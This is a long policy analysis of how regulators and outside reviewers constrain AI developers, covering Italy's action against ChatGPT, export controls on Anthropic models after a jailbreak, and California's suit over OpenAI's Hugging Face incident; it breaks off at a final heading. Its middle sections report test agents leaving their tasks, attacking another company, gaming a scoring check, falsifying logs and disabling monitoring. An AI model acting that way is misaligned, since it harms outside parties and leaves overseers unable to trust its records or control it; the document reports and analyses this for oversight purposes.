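Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, can restrict a company's use of personal data before it has finished investigating. It did this to OpenAI on March 30, 2023. The Garante had tested ChatGPT and found that its answers about people were not always accurate, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI reinstates ChatGPT service in Italy after meeting Garante Privacy’s demands*. The Garante also objected that children could get answers unsuitable for their age. The order only required OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, but a chatbot cannot answer people without processing what they type. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would stop offering ChatGPT in Italy, according to The Decoder (2023).

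OpenAI's managers met the Garante by video on April 5 and then asked it to lift the restriction. The Garante listed nine measures in the order that followed, *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023*, and promised to suspend the restriction once OpenAI had carried out the first seven. The table combines some of the measures and adds what someone outside the company could have checked.

| What OpenAI had to do | Deadline in 2023 | What an outsider could check |
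|---|---|---|
| Explain how it uses people's data for training, and show this to Italian users before they sign up | April 30 | The notice itself |
| Let people object to the use of their data for training | April 30 | Whether the tool exists, but not whether OpenAI then leaves the data out |
| Let people have false information about them corrected, or erased if correction is impossible | April 30 | Whether ChatGPT still repeats the false information |
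| Stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data | April 30 | The new legal basis, though not whether it is valid |
| Ask users their age | April 30 | Whether the question appears, though a child can lie |
| Propose a system to verify age | Plan by May 31, in use from September 30 | Whether the system stops children |
| Run a campaign in the Italian media about training data | May 15 | Whether the campaign ran |

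On April 28 the Garante let ChatGPT return, 29 days after its first order. OpenAI had sent a note describing its changes, according to ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023). The Garante could confirm many of them by opening the website, so it needed an outside reviewer less than the FDA did at Ranbaxy. But the website did not show what happened to a person's data after that person objected.

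OpenAI's burden of proof was light because it only had to show that it had made specific changes, not that ChatGPT was accurate or safe for children. The Garante kept some leverage because it had only suspended the restriction and could act again if the changes proved inadequate. It also continued its investigation.

That investigation was much less successful. In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis and had not been open enough with users, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). A court in Rome annulled the fine on March 18, 2026, along with an order to run a media campaign about training, according to *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026), an announcement by OpenAI's law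 firm, Wilson Sonsini.

The court ruled only on who could fine OpenAI, not on whether it had broken the law. Under EU privacy rules, the authority in the country where a company has its main European office normally leads any case against it. OpenAI had no such office when it launched ChatGPT, but regulators had recognized its Irish office as its main one by the time the Garante decided on the fine. The court held that the Garante had therefore lost its authority to decide the case.

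*Establish, Then Escape?*, an analysis of the judgment for the European Law Blog, objects that Ireland may have no authority over conduct that ended before the Irish office existed, in which case nobody can punish it. Another company under investigation in several European countries could escape a fine in the same way by opening an office in one of them shortly beforehand. A commentator for the Cross-Border Data Forum had questioned the size of the fine but considered the underlying violations hard to dispute.

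The emergency restriction led OpenAI to change ChatGPT within a month, while the fine took about 20 months to impose and was later overturned. A regulator that can stop a service has less need to win a slow case afterwards. But the Garante acted so quickly that OpenAI lost its Italian service before anyone had established a violation, which would have been a serious injustice if the Garante had been wrong.

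### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, which is built into the social network X. In early January 2026, people were using it to turn photographs of real women and children into sexual images. Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10 and Malaysia did so a day later, according to news reports at the time. Malaysia's communications regulator had already sent the companies two notices. It thought their replies relied too heavily on user reports of abuse and wanted safeguards that would prevent the images.

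Malaysia restored access to Grok on January 23, after X told the regulator that it had added safeguards. Indonesia followed on February 1, after X sent a letter listing the steps it was taking. Indonesia said it could block Grok again if it found further violations. Both governments held X responsible for Grok but relied largely on the company's own assurances, and both promised to keep monitoring it.

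A letter can show what safeguards a company has promised but not whether they work. A government can test safeguards against prohibited images without access to the company by asking the chatbot for such images, but it would have to try many wordings and repeat the tests whenever the company changed the model.

### Anthropic's models and export control

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected partners for defensive work. It offered Fable 5 to the public with more safeguards, including smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that detect and block dangerous requests.

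Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) for Fable 5, and the government learned of it. On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could comply only by disabling both models for all customers.

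Two weeks later, OpenAI also limited a release at the government's request.

| | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government action | Licence requirement under export control law | Request from two White House offices |
| Timing | Three days after release | Before release |
| Stated concern | A jailbreak, and possible use by foreign military intelligence | Hacking ability similar to that of Mythos |
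| Immediate effect | Both models offline worldwide | Access for about 20 companies that the government had approved |
| End of the limits | Partial on June 26, complete on June 30 | Public release on July 9 |

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS, the bureau that banned ZTE, impose a licence requirement on one company immediately without publishing a rule. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), he cited a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule about exports that might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The second is an odd basis for the order, which covered all foreign nationals.

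The larger legal question is whether a company exports a model when it lets a foreigner use it. The model stays on the company's computers, and the user sees only its answers. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought BIS did not yet have that power.

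Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds one possible government reply unconvincing, namely that a foreign rival can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers. Experts can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, but BIS withdrew the controls a week later, so the next developer to receive such a letter will not know whether it would stand up in court.

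### Who had to prove what

The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic answered that the technique found only minor flaws and that the government had given it no written evidence. It later tested whether other models could reproduce the technique's results. Many weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report.

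Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so others who had the report could repeat the test. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report. There was also reason to suspect a political motive, because the government had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

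BIS could act without settling any of this. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that no other department had to approve the letter, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic then had to persuade the Commerce Department to restore a product that had already been on the market. It bore as heavy a burden of proof as Ranbaxy had under FDA's import alert, but FDA had inspected Ranbaxy's plants and found violations before issuing the alert.

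Anthropic also could not rely on its pre-launch testing. It says the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organizations had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that the US government had approved the release. Three days later the government effectively reversed itself. New evidence can justify such a reversal, but a developer has less reason to submit to testing if passing protects it so briefly.

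To end the restriction, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that the classifier also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. The company promised to give the government earlier access to important new models, tell it quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. These measures resemble settlement terms, but they have no fixed length or stated release criteria.

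Lutnick allowed a limited return of Mythos 5 on June 26, after deciding that Anthropic had appropriate safeguards, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew all the controls four days later.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was the main government tester. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that judgment applies to the old safeguards, it weakens the case for the original order. But only Anthropic's summary of CAISI's findings is public.

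It is also unclear how much the decisions depended on CAISI. Lutnick said he lifted the controls because of BIS's evaluation of the risks, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis before the June 12 letter, however, Kessler pointed to CAISI. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, writes in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that CAISI's staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of this period. (Ball was about to join OpenAI.)

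CAISI was at least outside the company, unlike the managers who wrote Facebook's privacy controls. But Hatheway (2026) points out in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that CAISI depends on developers' voluntary cooperation and describes itself as the industry's main contact in government. It also belongs to the department that imposed the restriction, and a finding that there had been little to fix could embarrass that department.

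### A request that OpenAI could hardly refuse

The White House cyber and science offices asked, but did not order, OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 because the model had "Mythos-like" ability, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Nobody had reported a jailbreak or accused the company of anything. OpenAI had expected it might have to release the model in stages, but it had not expected the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

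OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said that the strongest version had found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but had not built a complete working attack by itself. This put it below the highest level of cyber risk under OpenAI's own rules. The government wanted its own assessment, so CAISI did more tests and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI announced the public release on July 7.

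A White House official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) denied that the government had approved anything. The official said that companies alone decide when to release a model, and an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2 rules out mandatory licensing. The order instead told agencies to set up voluntary testing, in which a developer could share a model with the government up to 30 days before release.

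This describes the law accurately but leaves out the pressure on OpenAI. The government had just forced a competitor's models offline, and Kessler later told Congress that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if companies did not follow the voluntary route. Delay is also expensive because, as Ball notes, a developer earns back much of a model's training cost in the first few months, before competitors catch up. A company in that position will usually agree to a request, which leaves it no order to challenge in court.

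The government also faced strong pressure to back down. ZTE's ban lasted 89 days, and Anthropic's restriction lasted 18. Five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) warned in August that customers who could lose an American model without notice might switch to Chinese ones. They asked the administration to publish its criteria for imposing and lifting restrictions, give companies a way to reply and appeal, and say whether outside experts could take part in testing.

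Anthropic itself says that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a fair and open process. The emergency orders in the proposed FRONTIER Act are one attempt to write such a power into law. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group ARI, also calls for a defined procedure, with standards that developers do not set alone.

The missing standard matters most for jailbreaks, because Anthropic doubts that any developer can prevent all of them. A government that insisted on none would never let a model return. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, are drafting a scale that would score a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's jailbreak would score very low on the first criterion if weaker models could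 do the same work. A regulator could use the scale to decide when to act and when to stop, but someone other than the companies being judged would need to write it, and someone other than the developer would need to do the scoring.

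## OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, days after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public, its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI then let outside researchers examine the attack, on terms it negotiated and could have refused. California sued OpenAI in November, asking a court to impose changes on the company. In early December the case was less than three weeks old, and the state's claims were still allegations.

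### The attack

On July 7, OpenAI began testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, in which agents downloaded private data. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at finding out how OpenAI would score the test. Many of these agents had received tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test's design, so they looked for ways to cheat. This account comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21, according to Boone's Associated Press report, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging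 Face hack* (2026).

### A review on OpenAI's terms

No regulator ordered METR's review. On July 28 METR published a proposal for how outsiders should investigate such incidents, and the next day it agreed with OpenAI to investigate this one. An OpenAI spokesperson later said that the company had "commissioned" an independent report (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). METR took no payment, as is its policy for independent assessments, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by its estimate, to analyse the evidence.

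Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, did the work at OpenAI's offices. They had planned a two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in all. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another. METR published its report on August 26, ten days after the last visit. By comparison, TD Bank's monitor may take 270 days to deliver a first report.

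The review was quick partly because it was narrow. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about what the agents did between June 26 and July 13 and why. They left out whether the attack was part of a pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether its planned fixes would help. They also left out the agents' use of similar message boards in training since May, and a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. METR had acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months and that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

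That scope was reasonable for a first account of the attack, but a monitor would have to judge whether OpenAI's controls would prevent another one, which METR had agreed not to do.

OpenAI also influenced what METR published. METR could describe the scope and terms of the review, but OpenAI could remove any other nonpublic information. OpenAI limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, though METR's private version had more than a hundred, and removed some details of how it had trained the main model. METR says at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions. OpenAI also commented on the report's emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes in response.

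METR knew that a harsh report might discourage AI developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It acknowledges that this concern influenced some of its judgment calls during drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions. Unlike the consultants whom New York punished, METR did not depend on the company it reviewed for money, but it did need OpenAI's permission for access. Reviewers paid from a central fund, as in Gujarat, would still need a right of access that the company could not withdraw.

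Readers made much the same criticism in comments on the LessWrong forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*. One argued that nobody should call the report independent when OpenAI could redact it and refuse access next time. The same reader wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates plane crashes. Another reader pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the team return for more data. Both points are fair, because OpenAI was more open than it had to be but could have stopped cooperating at any time.

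### What METR found and what it could not check

METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognized it was outside their assigned task. They also worked together on ways to falsify records of their actions, and in roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, they had succeeded in falsifying small parts of those records. They were mostly trying to fool an automatic check they expected OpenAI to run on how they got their answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents could have earned a perfect score within hours by submitting answers they had already worked out.

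The falsified records are a serious problem for any outside reviewer. ZTE's employees knew they were under investigation when they destroyed documents to mislead investigators. OpenAI's agents tampered with records during an ordinary test, and METR found that the agents were rarely trying to hide anything from people. A reviewer of an AI developer therefore cannot assume that a log is accurate just because no employee has altered it.

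METR also had to work out whether OpenAI had given it enough of the evidence. On the first visit it received about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more. On August 3 it proposed that OpenAI collect a much broader set. OpenAI replied that this would take substantial extra time, and METR agreed to continue with what it had as long as it could describe the gap in its report.

METR then picked messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. Of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, it could trace only three to agents in its transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that METR had roughly 30% of the relevant activity. By August 12, OpenAI had collected a more complete set of transcripts, and METR now believes it saw a little over 90% of what agents did on the main message board.

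A court's monitor can usually demand documents. METR could not, but it could tell the public that it had seen less than half of the evidence. That may have helped persuade OpenAI, which had little to gain from publicizing a review that had missed so much of the evidence. The sampling method would also be useful to a court's monitor. PwC seems to have had no comparable way to find out what Facebook had left out of its privacy assessments.

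METR also could not question the research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had shut it down and, by its own account, closed it off even to its own researchers. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarize them, even though that model had run the remaining 5% or so of the agents in the attack. One of its summaries failed to make clear that an agent using stolen credentials had acted maliciously and deceptively. METR did not catch the model lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

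A monitor with more time could read more of the transcripts and have another developer's model check the first model's work, but no monitor could read everything that tens of thousands of agents do in a week. In October METR published a separate review of how OpenAI monitors its agents internally, which also reported weaknesses.

*Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public*, a commentary on LessWrong, calls it "highly fortunate" that OpenAI's agents attacked another company, because otherwise nobody outside OpenAI would have learned of its internal failures. That is hard to be sure of, but voluntary review does depend on a company deciding that an incident is worth showing to outsiders.

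### The conditions OpenAI accepted in 2025

OpenAI was already subject to safety conditions when the attack happened. It started as a nonprofit, and the attorneys general of California, where it is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, protect the assets of charities. In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also consider a stated public purpose. Either attorney general could have sued to stop the change, so both could ask for concessions.

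California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accepted OpenAI's recapitalization plan on October 28, 2025. He said the state had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement of no objection at the same time. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept a safety and security committee that can halt a model's release. On safety questions, the directors of the business must put OpenAI's mission ahead of shareholders' returns. California's agreement is binding and has the committee review each model's safety and security, according to the newsletter Shopifreaks, which summarized a POLITICO report (*California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

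This was a kind of conditional licence, but OpenAI needed it only once, so the two states had much less to withhold after the restructuring. The committee is part of OpenAI, so the agreements did not require an outside reviewer to oversee the company's testing. The power to halt a release was of little use in July, because the model mainly responsible for the attack was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Conditions for an AI developer need to cover what it does with models inside the company.

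Critics have asked Bonta to reopen the agreement. The Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, publicly called on him to check whether the Foundation is keeping its commitments and whether its structure gives the charity's assets independent oversight. Teri Olle, who directs the group's California branch, cited evidence from a high-profile lawsuit and warned that the matter would remain a liability for OpenAI's investors until he intervened. The group was mainly worried about the charity's money and conflicts of interest, and its request does not establish that OpenAI broke the agreement's safety terms.

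### California's complaint

Bonta's office was investigating the attack by early September, and other states were also pressing OpenAI for answers. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes a coalition of 15 states. California served a subpoena on September 30, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). The state sued 47 days later in San Francisco Superior Court, naming the Foundation and the business as defendants.

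The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two claims. The first is under the Unfair Competition Law, which also protects consumers. It prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and the state can sue without showing that any particular customer lost money. California alleges that OpenAI assured the public it was testing its models securely and under close watch when it was not. The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, which in California law means something that harms or interferes with a considerable number of people at once. The state argues that the next escape puts anyone with an internet-connected computer at risk. It has not sued for breach of the 2025 agreement.

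Part of the deception claim rests on OpenAI's own safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. According to Headwaters Wire, California alleges that OpenAI failed to set up the continuous monitoring that the framework calls for. If a court accepts this argument, states could use consumer law to enforce promises that no AI statute required developers to make. Developers might respond by promising less, although California's SB 53 now requires the largest ones to publish a framework.

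California alleges that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". The complaint's opening pages do not define a loss of control or list the incidents, so the count could include trivial cases as well as serious ones. California blames OpenAI for the lack of detail, alleging that the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to describe all the incidents it knew of. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) also reports the obstruction as an accusation.

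OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem since July. He cited its published reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying misbehaviour by agents. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. In his quoted statement, he did not address the figure of 80 or say what OpenAI had withheld.

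METR's report and OpenAI's disclosures support some of the factual claims in the complaint, but they do not establish that OpenAI broke the law.

| California's allegation | What METR or OpenAI has reported | What the state still has to show |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI removed safeguards from dangerous models during tests | METR found that OpenAI had deliberately turned off GPT-5.6 Sol's filters against hacking, which would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions | That this was unreasonable, since a test of a model's full hacking ability may require it |
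| OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped | An agent gained administrator access to an internal system on June 26. Agents' activity caused an outage on July 4. OpenAI paused some tests, made changes, and approved a restart on July 7 | That OpenAI knew or should have known the changes were inadequate |
| OpenAI misled the public about its monitoring | OpenAI disclosed in October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring | That its earlier assurances were misleading when it made them |
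| OpenAI lost control of agents over 80 times | OpenAI gave the state this figure, according to the complaint | What the incidents were and how much danger they posed |
| OpenAI obstructed the investigation | OpenAI says it has engaged constructively | What it withheld and whether it had a legal reason to |

California's strongest evidence seems to be that agents were communicating without permission again by July 8, the day after OpenAI approved the restart. OpenAI can answer that it investigated, replaced the affected system and believed it had fixed the flaw. METR did not examine whether that belief was reasonable, so the state will need internal records to prove its case.

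OpenAI has a point about being singled out. METR mentions that other companies' agents have also set up unauthorized message boards, and Johnson reports testimony to Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test. But a dangerous practice can still be a nuisance even if the whole industry follows it. Its spread to other developers is a better reason to regulate them all than to excuse OpenAI.

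### What the state is asking for

The complaint's title lists the relief sought as abatement (an order to remove a nuisance), an injunction, civil penalties and other equitable relief. Headwaters Wire also lists disgorgement, the surrender of profits from the unlawful conduct, and Boone reports that Bonta wants this from OpenAI. Smalley reports a request to restore money that people and organizations lost. The civil penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

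None of these accounts mentions a monitor, an auditor or any other outside reviewer. "Other equitable relief" is broad enough to cover one, and the state could ask for one later, but it would be inaccurate to describe the suit as an attempt to put OpenAI under a monitor.

The penalties would depend on how a judge counted violations. If each of 80 losses of control counted once against both defendants, the total would be $400,000. Headwaters Wire reports an allegation that the agents took about 17,600 separate actions against Hugging Face, and counting each of those would bring the total to $88 million. Counting the customers OpenAI misled could raise it further. Wells Fargo's growth cap suggests that an injunction restricting OpenAI's activities could cost the company much more than $400,000.

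OpenAI has already shown that it can stop some of its work. According to the complaint, as reported by Headwaters Wire, it announced on September 25 a pause in training its most capable models and ended the pause on October 1, the day after California's subpoena. Because the pause was voluntary, OpenAI did not have to show anyone that it was safe to resume, which an injunction could require.

### What a judge could order

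Under California's Unfair Competition Law, a judge may make any orders necessary to prevent an unfair practice, including appointing a receiver (Business and Professions Code, section 17203). A receiver takes control of property or a business on the court's behalf, which is far more intrusive than monitoring. A judge could therefore probably order OpenAI to keep its test agents off the internet, report every escape, and pay for an outsider to check its compliance. Anyone who intentionally violates such an injunction owes up to $6,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. These penalties would mean little to OpenAI, but a judge could also hold the company in contempt.

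California has used a monitor in the same court before. In 2021 a San Francisco judge approved a settlement of antitrust claims against Sutter Health, a hospital chain. Sutter paid $575 million and accepted a monitor for at least ten years. Sutter agreed to those terms, but a judge would need stronger grounds to impose a monitor on a company that objected.

The leading California precedent for court-supervised abatement concerns lead paint. Ten cities and counties sued companies that had promoted it for use in homes, and a trial judge ordered three of them to pay $1.15 billion into a fund to find and remove the hazard. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Company* (2017), a state appeals court upheld their liability but limited the fund to houses built before 1951. It sent the case back to the trial judge to recalculate the amount and hold a hearing on appointing a receiver. Any money left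 after four years was to go back to the companies. The companies settled in 2019 for $305 million.

The case shows that a California court can make companies pay to remove a danger and can supervise how the money is spent. It also shows how slow this can be, since the first suit was filed in 2000. OpenAI would replace its current models many times before a case that long ended. A preliminary injunction would be much faster, because a judge can grant one before trial if the state shows that it is likely to win and that waiting would do more harm than granting it.

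Lead paint also stays on the wall until someone removes it, whereas the attack on Hugging Face is over. To get an abatement order, California has to show that OpenAI's testing is still dangerous, and OpenAI will point to the safeguards it has added since July. The state alleges that the danger continues and cites other incidents, including attacks on foreign government databases that hold health information. The judge will need to know whether the new safeguards work. OpenAI and METR had agreed to leave that question out of METR's August review, so the review cannot settle it.

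Other courts have been reluctant to extend nuisance law. Oklahoma's highest court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson in 2021 because it thought the law did not cover the sale of a lawful product. California's judges have been more receptive, but testing software is very different from painting houses. The deception claim is more conventional and may be easier to win. But an order based only on deception might just require OpenAI to describe its testing accurately, which it could do without making the testing safer.

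A settlement may be the most likely route to an outside reviewer. OpenAI could avoid a trial in which the state would use the company's internal records, and California could get terms that a judge might hesitate to impose. OpenAI has promised under a White House accord to hire outside auditors, so it could argue that a second reviewer is unnecessary. Closer supervision by the FAA helped Boeing avoid a monitor in much the same way. California would then have to decide whether an auditor chosen by OpenAI was enough. The two sides could also ask the court to enter their terms as a consent decree, as the FDA and Ranbaxy did.

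## AI laws and bills: what they allow after a violation

California has a statute for frontier AI developers, SB 53, but it is suing OpenAI under general consumer and nuisance law. SB 53 lets the state do little beyond imposing a fine. New laws in New York and Illinois likewise rely mainly on duties that apply to every large developer, whatever its record. The European Union can go further, because the European Commission can send its own experts to test a model and then restrict the model's sale. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would put the largest developers under permanent outside review, but it would not make that review stricter for a company that has broken the rules.

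### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. If it doesn't, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. Departing from the framework is a violation, so the state would not have to prove that the company deceived anyone, which it must do in part of the OpenAI case. But SB 53 does not require outside audits, and it gives no official the power to block a model's release. The legislature had earlier passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which required annual audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

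New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and uses the same revenue threshold. Developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*), but $3 million is at most 0.6% of a covered developer's annual revenue. The act also creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The department previously found that Deloitte and PwC had softened reports on banks, so the office's staff should know how a client can influence an outside reviewer.

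Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. They are routine, so if a violation happens soon after one, the next could be almost a year away.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act against developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information from a developer. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model if that information is not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if it wants to investigate a danger serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate the model on its behalf and require the developer to give them access to it, including its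 source code.

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it under Article 101 up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

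A developer can also offer commitments to reduce a risk, and the Commission can make them binding, much like a consent order. The commitments could include regular outside review for several years, which would be close to a monitorship. However, Article 101 does not separately list a broken commitment as a reason for a fine, so the Commission might first have to prove a breach of the Act or request a new measure.

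None of this happens automatically after a violation, but the Commission can evaluate a model more than once and has much more discretion than any American state. It also has exclusive power over these models, so a developer couldn't escape a fine by opening an office in another EU country during the case, as OpenAI in effect did in its Italian case.

Some developers think the European rules are too vague and demanding. In July 2025, Meta refused to sign the Commission's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond what the Act required.

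### Who would review whom under the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House on July 23, two days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office. The bill grew out of a much broader draft the two had released in June, which also covered workforce development, AI literacy and international standards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

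The bill creates three groups of developers. Each group has all the duties of the one before it.

| | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Anyone who has begun training a model with more than 10^26 calculations | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
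| Main duties | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Publish and follow a safety framework; register with the government | Answer a verifier's recommendations in writing |
| Outside review | None required | Annual audit | Annual audit, and continuing assessment by an independent verification organization (IVO) that reports at least every six months |

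The top group probably contains only about five companies. They would get both kinds of outside reviewer. The annual audit checks whether a developer follows its own framework, and the IVO, like a monitor, judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The IVO must also examine models that the developer uses only internally, which matters because the Hugging Face attack came mostly from an unreleased research model.

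The FRONTIER Act requires developers to give auditors and verifiers access to staff, systems and unredacted records. An IVO must send its reports to the developer and the government at the same time, as Ranbaxy's data expert did. Developers must publish a redacted copy of each audit and assessment within 30 days, so the public would learn far more than it did about HSBC or ZTE.

But developers would hire their own reviewers, which raises the conflict of interest that Weil described. Under the bill, an auditor's fee cannot depend on the result, and a developer and its auditor cannot have a financial interest in each other. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set the rules on verifiers' conflicts of interest. A developer could still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year.

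The standard verifiers must apply is also hard to use. A developer meets it if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate either the benefits or the risk. A verifier who expects a model to have enormous economic benefits could accept a very large risk, and the government would struggle to show that the verifier was wrong.

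### What happens when a verifier finds a problem

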